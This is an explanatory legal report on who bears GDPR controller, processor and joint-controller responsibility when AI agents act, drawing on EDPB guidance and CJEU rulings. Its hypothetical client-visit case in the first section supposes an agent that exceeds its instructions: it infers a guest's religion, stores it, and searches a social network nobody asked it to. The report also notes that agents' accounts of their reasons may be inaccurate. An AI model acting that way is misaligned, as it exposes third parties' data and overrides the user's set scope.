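# Who is responsible when an AI agent acts: testing the controller and processor roles of data protection law

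## Who takes part when an AI agent acts, and why look to data protection law?

An AI agent is a software system, built on a language model, that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through other software. When someone asks it to renew an insurance policy or arrange a trip, the agent searches, writes messages, fills in forms and pays. One task usually involves several companies: one that trained the model, another that turned it into a product, and others that run the websites and services the agent uses. If private information about someone other than the user ends up with a company that didn't need it, which of these companies is responsible?

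Since 1995, European data protection law has divided responsibility among companies that handle the same information. It separates the controller, who decides why and how to use information about people, from the processor, who handles that information on the controller's behalf. Lawyers and regulators are now testing these roles on AI agents. Whether the roles fit depends first on how agents work and who takes part when one acts.

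### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A language model takes in text and produces text. A chatbot with nothing else attached only gives an answer, and a person decides what to do with it. To make an agent, developers connect the model to databases, a memory and programs that act on the outside world. Britain's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), described agents this way in January 2026 and excluded chatbots without external tools, although some companies market them as agents. Adding a search function does not make a chatbot an agent either. In *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which joins four British regulators, distinguishes agents by a loop of planning and acting that completes a task of several steps.

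In rough outline, ordinary software around the model gives it the goal and a list of tools it may call, such as a calendar or a payment service. The model writes a plan and then a request to one of the tools. The software sends the request and returns the reply to the model, which uses it to write the next request, and so on until the task is finished. Any of these requests can carry personal information out of the organisation. The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, treats them in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) as partial outputs to the outside world. The user and the organisation may not notice them, because they are not the end result.

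Memory also has to be added, since a language model has none of its own. Short-term memory holds the steps of the current task. Long-term memory carries facts from one session to the next and can grow into a profile of the user. Logs also accumulate in the agent's own components and at the services it calls. A remark in an email the agent read in March can therefore affect a booking in June, and several companies may hold copies of the remark.

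The user's instruction settles little, and this matters for the law. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, separate the goal, which the user sets, from the solution, which the user leaves to the agent. A user who says "Sort out the trip" does not specify which data the agent will use or which companies will receive them. The same instruction can also lead to different steps on another day because a web page has changed or a reply is slow. The AEPD attributes this variation to weak control over sources, tools and versions, not to the nature of agents, but it accepts that control becomes harder as the system becomes more complex.

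### The chain of parties

The *model developer* trains the general-purpose model. It knows the model's weaknesses better than anyone else, but it doesn't know what tasks other people will give the model. A change it makes affects many agents, since nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* ran on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini). If the model developer also hosts the model, its logs may contain information about people from many unrelated activities.

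The *agent provider* turns a model into an agent and offers it to others. It chooses the available tools, designs the agent's memory and decides when the agent must ask for approval. Sometimes the model developer is also the agent provider, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT Agent. In other cases the provider is a separate company, such as HubSpot, which sells business software and builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models.

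The *deployer* is the organisation that uses an agent in its own activities. It can typically decide which files the agent may open, cap its spending, or require it to ask before it reads certain data. In the *Data protection and privacy risks* chapter of its report, the ICO lists such controls and adds that an organisation without full control over an agent's behaviour still controls whether to use it. However, the deployer cannot see inside the model. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a platform like HubSpot's as a joint product. The platform cannot anticipate every way its customers will use it, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model.

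The *user* gives the agent its task, at work or in private life. Users know what they want and often know the people concerned. Their power to step in depends on the product. Some agents in the Index ask the user before they log in or pay, but five of the 30 gave users no easy way to steer a running task.

A *tool provider* runs a service that the agent calls, such as a booking site, a mail server or another agent. It controls what its service does with the data it receives, but it may not know that the data came from an agent. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents disclose by default that they are AI. Six identified themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser does.

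Another party is the person the data is about, who may have no dealings with any of these companies. The ICO uses the term "invisible processing" for cases where people are unaware that an organisation is using their information. Someone who does not know about the processing cannot object to it or ask about it.

Reed and colleagues conclude that nobody in the chain sees the whole system, and that a rule placing every duty on one party would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. The DRCF calls this the "many hands problem". Reed and colleagues, whose project was funded by Microsoft, which sells agents, would still hold the organisation that uses the agent responsible first. An online shop also depends on other companies, such as a hosting company, a payment firm and a courier, but it picks them beforehand. An agent may select a tool provider in the middle of a task,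 and the deployer may learn the provider's name only afterwards or never.

The names of these parties can be confusing because their meanings vary between sources. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets rules for AI systems according to their risk, uses the terms "provider" and "deployer", but Reed and colleagues use "deployer" in a different sense.

| Term used here | Who it is | In the AI Act | In Reed and colleagues |
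|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | trains the general-purpose model | provider of the model | developer |
| Agent provider | turns the model into an agent and offers it | provider of the AI system | deployer |
| Deployer | organisation that uses the agent in its own activities | deployer | user |
| User | person who gives the agent its task | no role of its own | user |
| Data subject | person whom the data are about | affected person | recipient, if the agent's action reaches that person |

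Singapore's framework for agents, like the AI Act, counts organisations that use agents as deployers, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. "Recipient" also has two meanings. In data protection law it means whoever receives personal data, while Reed and colleagues use it for the person or organisation that experiences the AI's action. From here on, this report uses the meanings in the left-hand column.

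### A client visit for eight guests

In a hypothetical case, a consultancy with 20 staff subscribes to an agent and connects it to the company's mail and calendars. The consultancy is the deployer. The agent provider built the agent on another company's model. An employee, the user, asks the agent to organise a two-day visit for eight guests from a client, for no more than €6,000.

The agent reads mail and calendars to find dates, names and travel plans. One guest has asked for kosher meals in a message. The agent infers that the guest is Jewish and stores this in its long-term memory. It passes some of the correspondence to an online translation service. It then sends the guest list to a hotel platform, whose own agent replies and arranges the rooms. The employee's agent pays from the consultancy's account. It also looks up one of the guests on a social network, which nobody asked it to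 do. The employee receives a confirmation and an itinerary that is within budget.

The task went well from the employee's point of view, which is part of the difficulty. The DRCF warns of "bundling", where an agent can collect data, accept terms, pay and share details with third parties in quick succession, without the user experiencing each step as a separate decision. The ICO expects that agents may infer sensitive facts in unexpected ways and seek out new information without the knowledge of the person concerned. Both happen in this case without any malfunction or attack.

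The AEPD discusses a similar example, in which an agent arranges an employee's trip. It sensibly starts by comparing the agent to an office assistant or outside travel agency doing the same things with the same data. The analysis of purpose, necessity and legal basis should be the same. This comparison works well for the hotel booking but less well for the social network, because an employer can ask an assistant what prompted the search, while an agent's account of its own reasons may be plausible without being accurate.

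### Why the roles of data protection law are a candidate

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on information about people. It has applied since May 2018 and builds on a 1995 directive. As Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) explain in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, it gives effect to a constitutional right. Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to the protection of their personal data and requires an independent authority to oversee compliance with the rules. Britain has kept its own version, the UK GDPR, so British guidance remains useful here.

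Its basic terms are broad. *Personal data* are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, the *data subject*. The guest's name is personal data, and so is the inference about religion, even if it is wrong. Religious belief also belongs to the special categories of data, which the law protects more strictly. *Processing* covers any operation on personal data, from collection to deletion, so it includes every step of the client visit that involves a guest's details. A *supervisory authority* is the independent public body that enforces the law and hears complaints, such as the AEPD in Spain.

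The regulation assigns duties by function. Whoever in fact decides why and how to process the data is the controller, even if a contract calls that company a processor. This approach is attractive for AI agents because the companies involved sell much the same thing under very different labels and terms. Hoofnagle and colleagues stress that protections must follow the data, so a company has to vet its service providers and bind them by contract. This extends obligations to firms the data subject has never heard of.

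The AI Act is not a ready substitute for data protection law. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Act does not define an agent, although agents meet its definition of an AI system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that the Act leaves the processing of personal data mainly to the GDPR. The ICO insists that agents are not legal entities and that organisations remain responsible for how they use personal information.

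There are still reasons to doubt that these roles suit AI agents. The ICO lists determining who is controller and who is processor in the supply chain among the novel risks of agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that many duties already exist, but that they attach to particular roles and sectors and do not neatly fit a workflow that runs across many companies. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that it is difficult to specify in advance which data an agent will process and for what purposes. That makes it harder to apply a law that identifies the controller by its choice of purposes.

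*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) raises a different objection. It argues that data protection law treats the agent as the controller's instrument, and so settles who is liable for the processing but not whether the action was authorised, proportionate or reversible. This goes too far on proportionality, because the GDPR limits a controller to the data its purpose requires. But the objection holds for authorisation, because naming the consultancy as controller does not establish whether the employee's instruction covered the search on the social network.

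The GDPR also applies only to personal data. If the agent had spent €9,000, the dispute would be about contract and money, and the GDPR's controller and processor roles could at most serve as a model for dividing responsibility.

A workable template has to pass three tests. It must name a responsible party for every action, including those that nobody ordered. That party must be able to perform the duty, which takes both knowledge of the risk and some control over it. The injured person must also be able to find the party. A scheme may pass one test and fail another. If the law made the consultancy responsible for everything its agent does, the first test would be met and the guest would know where to complain, but the consultancy cannot see inside the model that produced the inference about religion. If the model developer were responsible instead, it would have more power to change the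 model's behaviour, but it has never heard of the guest, who has no obvious way to learn its name.

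## How does the GDPR tell a controller from a processor, and what does each owe?

Under Article 4(7) of the GDPR, the controller is the person or body that determines, alone or jointly with others, the purposes and means of processing personal data. The processor is a person or body that processes the data on the controller's behalf (Article 4(8)). The controller has most of the duties, and someone who is harmed can more easily get compensation from it than from the processor.

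The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 07/2020* (2021) give the fullest official interpretation of these definitions. The Board brings together the EU's supervisory authorities, so its guidelines are a good indication of how those authorities will decide a case, although courts can disagree.

### The elements of Article 4(7)

The Board splits the definition into five elements, starting with who can be a controller. Any natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body qualifies. In a company, the controller is normally the company itself, not the manager who took the decision or the employee in charge of data protection. An AI agent cannot be a controller, whatever it decides, because software is not on the list.

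The next element is the verb "determines". Sometimes the power to determine comes from a statute. If the law obliges municipalities to pay welfare benefits, a municipality is the controller of the applicants' financial details even if the law never uses that word. Where no statute settles the matter, the Board asks why the processing takes place and who decided that it should. Sometimes the answer follows from an organisation's role. An employer is ordinarily the controller of data about its staff, and an association is ordinarily the controller of data about its members.

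Lawyers call this a functional test. A contract is often good evidence of who decides, but its labels are not binding. If they were, a company could avoid its duties by adding a sentence to its standard terms.

The words "alone or jointly with others" allow several parties to be joint controllers of the same processing. "Purposes and means" refers to why and how the data is processed. A controller has to decide both, although it may leave part of the means to someone else.

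The last element, "of the processing of personal data", ties the role to a particular operation or set of operations. A software company can be the controller of its own staff records and the processor of its customers' records on the same server. A controller also doesn't need to see the data. In one of the Board's examples, a company hires a market researcher, tells it what to find out and receives only statistics. The company is still a controller because it commissioned the survey and set the questions.

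### Which decisions a processor may take

A customer often hires a specialist because the specialist knows better how to do the work, so the law has to leave processors some freedom. The Board distinguishes between essential and non-essential means. The controller decides the essential means, which are the choices closest to the purpose: which data to process, about whom, for how long, and who may have access. The processor may decide the non-essential means, which are practical matters such as the choice of software or the details of security.

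The Board uses payroll as an example. Suppose the consultancy with 20 staff from the client visit hires a payroll company. The consultancy specifies whom to pay, how much and by what date, how long to keep the records, and what to report to the tax office. The payroll company is a processor, even though it picks the software and decides which of its clerks can open the files. If it chose to keep the salary records for ten more years in case they proved useful, it would be deciding an essential means.

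A bank then pays the wages, also on the consultancy's order, but it decides for itself which details it needs for a transfer and how long to store them. The Board therefore treats the bank as a controller. It reaches the same conclusion about a taxi firm that takes bookings from companies and receives their passengers' names, because the firm sells transport rather than data handling and designed its booking platform without instructions from any customer.

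A company that works for a customer is therefore that customer's processor only if it is a separate organisation and handles the data for the customer's purposes instead of its own. The controller's own employees are not processors, because they act under its direct authority and count as part of it.

Controllers and processors are harder to tell apart when a provider designs a whole service and sells it to everybody on the same terms, as most cloud companies do. In the Board's view, the customer can still be the controller if it receives a detailed description of the service and makes the final decision to approve it. The provider may not change the essential elements later without the customer's approval.

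During the consultation on the draft guidelines, McAuley, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, asked the Board to clarify how much influence technology providers have over purposes and means, especially where they are clearly more powerful than their customers. The draft already said that a controller cannot justify accepting unlawful terms by pointing to the other side's bargaining power, as the law firm Elvinger Hoss noted in *EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*. The final version kept that position.

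This makes it easy to name a controller, but it equates the power to refuse a product with power over the processing. A small consultancy that can turn down a cloud service can hardly get the provider to redesign it.

### What the controller owes

Article 5 lists the principles that all processing must follow. For example, the controller must have a lawful ground and a specified purpose, collect no more data than the purpose requires, and delete the data when it is no longer needed for that purpose. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for complying with these principles and requires it to be able to demonstrate that it does. If a supervisory authority asks why the consultancy holds copies of its employees' passports, the consultancy can't rely on the absence of complaints and must give a reason, preferably one it recorded when it collected the copies.

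Article 24 requires the controller to put technical and organisational measures in place, such as access rules, staff training and deletion schedules, and to review them when necessary. The measures must match the risk to the people concerned, so a hospital has to do more than a bakery.

Article 25 requires the controller to build data protection into the processing both when it chooses the means and while the system is running. The controller must also make sure that, by default, the system processes only the data each purpose requires. If the payroll software has an optional field for religion that the consultancy doesn't need, the field should be off from the start.

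Article 35 requires the controller to carry out a *data protection impact assessment* before any processing likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, particularly where it uses new technology. The controller describes the planned operations and their purposes, examines whether they are necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks to people and sets out how it will reduce them. Large-scale use of health data requires an assessment, while an ordinary payroll for 20 people normally does not. If the risk would stay high despite the planned measures, the controller must consult the supervisory authority before starting the processing.

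The controller must also tell people what it does with their data and answer their requests for access, correction or deletion. All of these duties depend on the controller being able to describe the processing in advance, at least in outline.

### What the processor owes

Under Article 28(1), a controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance. The two must then enter into a binding contract that describes the subject, duration, nature and purpose of the processing, the type of data and the people concerned.

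Article 28(3) sets out much of what that contract must contain. The processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise, and must tell the controller at once if it believes an instruction breaks data protection law. It must bind its staff to confidentiality and keep the data secure. It must also help the controller answer requests from data subjects, handle security breaches and carry out impact assessments. When the service ends, it must delete or return the data, as the controller chooses. It must give the controller the information needed to check that it is meeting these duties, and must allow audits.

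Some of these duties bind the processor directly, regardless of the contract. Article 32 requires both controllers and processors to keep data secure. After a breach, the processor must notify the controller without undue delay. The controller must then notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

A processor needs the controller's written authorisation to pass work to another company, called a sub-processor. The controller can approve each company individually or give a general authorisation. With a general authorisation, the processor must tell the controller about every planned addition or replacement so that the controller can object. The sub-processor must accept the same data protection obligations, and if it fails to meet them, the first processor is liable to the controller. These rules depend on someone knowing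 the sub-processor's name before it receives the data.

### Processors that decide, and makers that never touch the data

Suppose the payroll company starts using the salary figures it holds from 300 employers to sell pay comparisons, without any customer asking it to. Under Article 28(10), a processor that infringes the regulation by determining purposes and means counts as a controller for that processing. The payroll company now needs its own lawful ground for using the salaries, and it must tell the employees about this use. It is still a processor for the monthly wage run.

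Under Article 28(10), a processor that takes over the controller's decisions also takes on the controller's heavier duties. Carelessness alone does not make it a controller. If the payroll company leaves a folder open to the internet, it breaches its security duty but remains a processor, because it has set no purpose of its own.

Other companies shape the processing without being controllers or processors. If the consultancy bought payroll software and ran it on its own computers, the software maker would decide the available fields and the default settings, but it would not process anyone's data. In recital 78 of the GDPR, the legislature wrote only that producers "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account when they design their products, so that controllers and processors can meet their obligations. Recitals are part of the explanatory preamble and create no obligations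 of their own.

Article 25 therefore puts indirect pressure on makers. A controller that takes it seriously will refuse a badly designed product, and the maker will lose a sale. This works if customers can judge the design and have alternatives to choose from.

### Who pays for the damage

Article 82 of the GDPR gives anyone who suffers damage from an infringement, whether financial or non-material, such as distress, a right to compensation from the controller or processor. The UK version, which the law firm Fieldfisher reproduces in *Article 82 Right to compensation and liability*, contains the same rule. The claimant has to show that an infringement caused them damage. An infringement alone is not enough, as the barristers' chambers 11KBW note in their summary of the case law.

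Under Article 82(2), any controller involved in unlawful processing is liable for the resulting damage. A processor is liable only if it breached a duty that the GDPR places specifically on processors, or if it acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. A payroll company that did neither owes no compensation, even if the consultancy had no right to collect the data.

Article 82(3) gives controllers and processors a narrow defence. The company must prove that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein* (2023) that the law presumes the controller is at fault unless it proves otherwise. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), hackers had taken data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. The court held that the agency could not escape liability merely because outsiders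 carried out the attack. It also accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage.

When more than one company is responsible for the same damage, Article 82(4) makes each of them liable to the injured person for the whole amount. Article 82(5) then lets a company that has paid in full recover from the others the part that corresponds to their responsibility.

Suppose the consultancy sends the payroll company copies of its employees' passports, which aren't needed to pay wages. The payroll company stores them in a folder without a password. A fraudster finds one of the copies and uses it to take out a loan, which costs the employee €10,000. Both companies broke the law, the consultancy by sharing unnecessary data and the payroll company by failing to secure it. Assume a court puts 30% of the responsibility on the consultancy and 70% on the payroll company.

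| Whom the employee sues | Pays the employee | Recovers from the other company | Bears in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll company | €10,000 | €3,000 | €7,000 |
| Consultancy | €10,000 | €7,000 | €3,000 |

The employee receives €10,000 either way and doesn't have to work out who did what. If the payroll company goes bankrupt, the consultancy, not the employee, may lose the €7,000. If the claimant sues both companies together, recital 146 lets national courts divide the compensation between them in the same case, as long as the claimant is still paid in full.

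The rule covers only controllers and processors that are involved in the same processing and are liable under the earlier paragraphs. If the payroll company had secured the folder and the passports had leaked from the consultancy's own mail server, the employee could claim only from the consultancy. The maker of the mail server's software, if it were neither a controller nor a processor, would owe nothing under Article 82, even if a flaw in its product had let the fraudster in. The article contains no formula for the percentages, so the companies have to agree on them or argue about them in court.

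The sums are often far smaller than €10,000. In a November 2024 case about data scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that around €100 could be enough for the mere loss of control over personal data, an amount few people will sue for on their own.

### What the pending reform would change

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The law firm Kennedys calls the GDPR changes limited in its summary, *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The amendments would not change the definitions of controller and processor, or Articles 24, 25, 28 and 82.

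Several of the controller's duties would become lighter, however. A controller could refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A business that handles little data, such as a craftsman with a few clients, would less often have to tell people what it can assume they already know. EU-wide lists of the kinds of processing that need an impact assessment would replace national ones, and controllers would get a common template for the assessment. Controllers would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to result in a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72.

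The Commission's proposed definition of personal data could have indirectly changed who counts as a controller or processor. Under it, information would not be personal data for a company with no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. A supplier that received records under code numbers and could not link them to anyone would in principle have fallen outside the GDPR and been neither controller nor processor. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position the member states agreed in October 2026 instead keeps the existing definition and adds standards for such coded data.

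In comments from January 2026, Germany proposed extending Article 25 to processors, so that they too would have to build in data protection by design and by default (Council of the EU, *Comments from MS on Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). It called the present allocation of duties insufficient because small companies are responsible for products whose data protection settings they often cannot control. It also wanted manufacturers to be accountable for what their products do by default. But it conceded that this might be too much for a quick simplification law and asked the Commission to examine the idea for a later reform.

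None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must still settle its own position before it can negotiate with the member states. The campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS counts more than 1,000 amendments from MEPs in its *Data Privacy Ranking*. In December 2026 the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that disagreements within the largest political group had paused Parliament's talks.

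## When do several parties become joint controllers?

Two companies that decide together why and how to use the same data are clearly joint controllers under Article 26(1) of the GDPR. Cases are harder when the parties never discussed the matter. One company builds a service, another uses it for its own purposes, and data about someone else pass between them. Each company then tends to say that the other is the controller.

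The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on five cases of this kind between 2018 and 2025. National courts referred all five, so the CJEU interpreted the law and left them to decide each dispute. The first three rulings concern the 1995 directive, but it defined a controller in almost the same way as the GDPR, and the Court still relies on those rulings.

### A Facebook page and the notes of door-to-door preachers

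Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein, a German education company, advertised its courses on a Facebook page. When someone visited the page, Facebook stored a small file, called a cookie, on that person's device, which let it recognise the browser for two years. Facebook used the information for its advertising business and gave the company free, anonymous statistics about its visitors. Neither told the visitors about this. In 2011 the regional data protection authority ordered the company to deactivate the page. The company objected that Facebook was responsible for the processing and that the company had no control over it.

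In *Judgment in Case C-210/16* (2018), the CJEU held a company that had opened a Facebook page jointly responsible with Facebook. The Court accepted that Facebook made the main decisions, but by opening the page, the company had given Facebook the opportunity to place cookies on visitors' devices, including those of people without a Facebook account. The company could also use filters to request figures on its audience's age, occupation, interests or purchases. The Court called this setting parameters and found that it influenced the processing. The company received only anonymous figures, but joint responsibility does not require every party to have access to the personal data. Merely having a Facebook account does not make someone jointly responsible.

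A month later the Court went further in *Jehovan todistajat* (C-25/17). Members of the Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland had taken notes on people they met while preaching door to door. They wrote down names, addresses, religious views and family circumstances as a memory aid for the next visit, without telling the people concerned. The religious community argued that it had not asked for these notes and never saw them.

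The Court first refused to treat the notes as a purely personal matter. It then held that the community was a controller together with the members who preached, and that this did not require written instructions. The community organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching, knew in general that members took notes, and the notes served its aim of spreading the faith. The Court has since used the formula from this case, under which a controller is anyone who exerts influence over the processing for their own purposes and, as a result, takes part in determining its purposes and means.

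This is a generous reading of "determines". Facebook's customer had at least chosen some settings that affected the data, whereas the community influenced the preaching, and its members took notes while doing it.

### The Like button and the limit by stages

Fashion ID, a German online clothes shop, put Facebook's Like button on its website. When a page loaded, the browser sent Facebook the visitor's IP address and some technical details, whether or not the visitor clicked the button or had a Facebook account. A consumer association sued the shop to stop these transfers.

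The Court ruled in July 2019 that Fashion ID (C-40/17), a clothes shop, was a joint controller with Facebook, but only for part of the processing. The case report by the barristers' chambers 5RB, *Fashion ID GmbH & Co KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW eV*, sets out the reasoning. The shop knew that the Facebook button it had installed collected and passed on data, and it exercised "decisive influence" because Facebook would not have received the data without the button. The shop also wanted more publicity for its clothes on Facebook, so the processing served the economic interests of both companies.

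The more important part of the ruling limits each party's responsibility. Processing can consist of several operations, and a party is a controller only for those whose purposes and means it helps determine. Fashion ID was responsible for collecting the data and sending them to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards, since it had no say in that.

The shop's duties were likewise limited to collection and transmission. It had to inform visitors about these two operations and, where the law required consent, obtain it for them. The Court gave these duties to the shop because it was best placed to perform them, since consent has to come before the data leave the browser and the visitor is on the shop's website at that moment.

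### A trade association that wrote the rules

IAB Europe is a Brussels association for the online advertising industry. It wrote a standard called the Transparency and Consent Framework, which websites use to record what their visitors agree to. A visitor makes choices in a pop-up window, and software turns these choices into a string of characters. The website shares the string with the brokers and platforms that bid for the right to show that visitor an advertisement. In 2022 the Belgian data protection authority fined IAB Europe €250,000. The association replied that it had only written a standard and had not processed any data.

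In March 2024 the Court held (C-604/22) that the string is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an IP address. It also found that IAB Europe could be a joint controller with its members. The association had its own purpose, to promote and enable the sale of advertising space. It exerted influence through rules that prescribed how to generate, store and share the string, and it could suspend a member that broke them. The ruling therefore also matters to companies that write protocols for AI agents.

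The Court again assessed the stages separately. IAB Europe was not automatically a controller for the targeted advertising that websites and platforms later carried out based on the recorded choices. An authority would have to show that it had influenced the purposes and means of that processing too. In May 2025, the Market Court in Brussels made the same distinction, treating IAB Europe as a joint controller for the string but not for the bidding that followed.

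### How the working rules fit together

| Ruling | Joint controller | Its own purpose | Its influence | What it saw of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wirtschaftsakademie* | Operator of a Facebook page | Promoting its courses | Opened the page and could set filters | Anonymous statistics |
| *Jehovan todistajat* | Religious community | Spreading its faith | Organised and encouraged the preaching | Nothing, by its own account |
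| *Fashion ID* | Online shop | Publicity for its clothes | Installed the button | Nothing that Facebook collected |
| *IAB Europe* | Trade association | Enabling the sale of advertising space | Wrote binding rules and specifications | Nothing directly |

In all four cases the joint controller, unlike a processor, had a purpose of its own. The parties' purposes don't have to be the same. Facebook wanted to sell advertising and Fashion ID wanted to sell clothes, and the same transfer of data served both purposes.

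The parties also do not need to make a decision together. In a 2023 ruling about a Lithuanian health centre (C-683/21), the Court explained that converging decisions are enough if they complement each other and have a tangible effect on the purposes and means of the processing. Facebook decided to offer a button that collects data, and the shop decided to install it. Without both decisions, the button would not have sent data about the shop's visitors to Facebook.

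However, sharing data does not by itself make parties joint controllers. The consultancy from the payroll example and the bank that pays its employees' wages are separate controllers, each for its own processing.

Suppose the consultancy puts another company's interactive map on its website to help clients find the office, and the map sends every visitor's IP address to the map company. Under the reasoning in *Fashion ID*, the consultancy would probably be a joint controller for collecting and transmitting the addresses. It would not be responsible if the map company later used them to build advertising profiles.

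A party can be a joint controller without having access to the data. Otherwise, a company could set up a profitable scheme and avoid being a controller by arranging never to see the data. But the rule also means that some controllers cannot answer a request for access from their own records, because they have none. The Court addresses this by not requiring joint controllers to bear equal responsibility. They may be involved at different stages and to different degrees, so an authority or court has to assess each party's share in the circumstances of the case.

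### A false advertisement in Romania

Russmedia Digital owns publi24.ro, a Romanian marketplace for classified advertisements. On 1 August 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement there that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it, and the copies stayed online. A court in Cluj awarded her €7,000, according to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025). A higher court reversed the award, finding that Russmedia only hosted what its users wrote.

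In February 2025, before the CJEU ruled, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges that Russmedia was a processor (CJEU, 2025). His opinion did not bind them. He reasoned that the advertiser alone had chosen the advertisement's purpose, which was to harm the woman, and the data in it. Russmedia probably did not know that the advertisement contained personal data. It determined the layout and other technical matters, but these were non-essential means, which a processor may choose.

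Russmedia's terms of use complicated this analysis because they allowed it to copy, modify and translate the advertisements, pass them to partners and delete them without giving a reason. Szpunar answered that Russmedia would become a controller once it actually did one of these things, and only for that operation.

The Grand Chamber, which hears the Court's most important cases, disagreed on 2 December 2025. The CJEU (2025) accepted that the advertiser had mainly determined the purposes and means, and that Russmedia had no part in the malicious aim. But Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, not only on behalf of advertisers, so it had helped determine another purpose, which was to make the data accessible to internet users in order to exploit the publication. The judges treated the rights Russmedia had reserved in its terms as evidence of this, whether or not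 it had used them.

According to the Court, a marketplace operator helps determine the essential means of publication when it sets the target audience, presentation, duration or headings of advertisements. Szpunar had classed the layout as a non-essential means. The Court added that Russmedia had allowed anonymous advertisements, which made it easier to publish data without consent. Russmedia and the advertiser were therefore joint controllers.

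Much of the disagreement is about how broadly to describe the purpose. Only the advertiser can say why this advertisement existed, but Russmedia can also say why its marketplace publishes advertisements at all. The Court did not explain why the broader description is right, beyond its usual argument that a wide definition of "controller" protects people effectively. But there is a good practical reason for it in this case, because on Szpunar's analysis the sole controller of the published data was a person nobody could identify. The woman could then have claimed against Russmedia only for breach of a processor's more limited duties.

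#### Checks before publication

The main novelty of *Russmedia* is what the Court required of the operator. The advertisement contained sensitive data, the Court's term for the GDPR's special categories. They include information about a person's sex life, and a false claim counts as well. An operator that knows or ought to know that such advertisements generally appear on its site must design the service to deal with them before publication. It has to:

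- identify advertisements that contain sensitive data;
- verify whether the advertiser is the person whose data appear in them;
- refuse publication if the advertiser is someone else, unless that advertiser can show that the person gave explicit consent or that another exception applies.

Szpunar had also wanted Russmedia to verify who its advertisers were, because it was a controller for their account details. But he saw no duty to check the content of advertisements systematically, according to the CJEU's press release on his opinion, *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-492/23* (2025). He and the Court therefore differed mainly on whether Russmedia had to check the advertisements, and much less on whether it had to identify the advertisers.

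The operator must also try to prevent other websites from copying sensitive advertisements, and must consider the technical measures available to do so. The Court held that a copy on another site does not by itself prove that the operator's measures were inadequate, and that the operator must have a chance to show that they were appropriate.

#### The loss of the hosting defence

Russmedia had behaved well by the standards of the older law on internet services. Article 14 of the e-Commerce Directive of 2000 exempts a company from liability for information it stores for its users, as long as the company does not know that the information is unlawful and removes it promptly once it finds out. Article 15 forbids member states to impose a general duty to monitor what users post. The Digital Services Act, the EU's newer law on online platforms, now contains both rules.

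The Court held that Russmedia could not use this defence against its duties under the GDPR, because the directive excludes questions that data protection law covers. The defence remains available for other matters, so a platform may be immune from one claim about an advertisement but still liable under the GDPR for the same advertisement.

The Court also stated that the GDPR's requirements do not amount to general monitoring. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, objects that the Court did not explain why. A platform arguably has to scan every advertisement to find all those with sensitive data. She also notes that the Digital Services Act does not repeat the directive's exclusion and instead applies "without prejudice" to the GDPR. That wording seems to point to the same result, but the Court has not yet ruled on it.

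Lawyers disagree about how far the judgment reaches. A commentary on LexBlog warns against overstating its value as a precedent, because the outcome seems to have depended on the design of Russmedia's marketplace and the unusually broad freedom its terms gave it. Woods reads the Court's factors as alternatives, any one of which might be enough, and notes that many sites have similar terms. Szpunar had also remarked that such terms are common among intermediaries. The broader reading fits the judgment better on who is a controller, because the Court's reasoning about presentation, duration and headings does not depend on the terms. But the Court tied the checks before publication to sensitive data and the risks of making it available to every internet user, so a service that passes ordinary data to a single recipient would not necessarily have to carry them out. British courts may consider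 the ruling but do not have to follow it, since it dates from after Brexit.

### What joint controllers have to agree

Article 26 requires joint controllers to make an arrangement that sets out who performs which duty, in particular who informs people about the processing and who deals with their requests. The arrangement must reflect the parties' real roles and may name a contact point. It is unnecessary to the extent that EU or national law already divides the duties. Joint control does not depend on the arrangement, so parties that never made a required one are still joint controllers and have also broken the law.

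Suppose the consultancy and a client organise a conference together and keep one list of participants. They agree that the consultancy will inform the participants and answer their requests, while the client looks after the database. A participant then asks the client for a copy of her data. Under Article 26(3), she may exercise her rights against either of them, regardless of their arrangement. The client can ask the consultancy to prepare the reply, but it cannot tell her to ask the consultancy instead.

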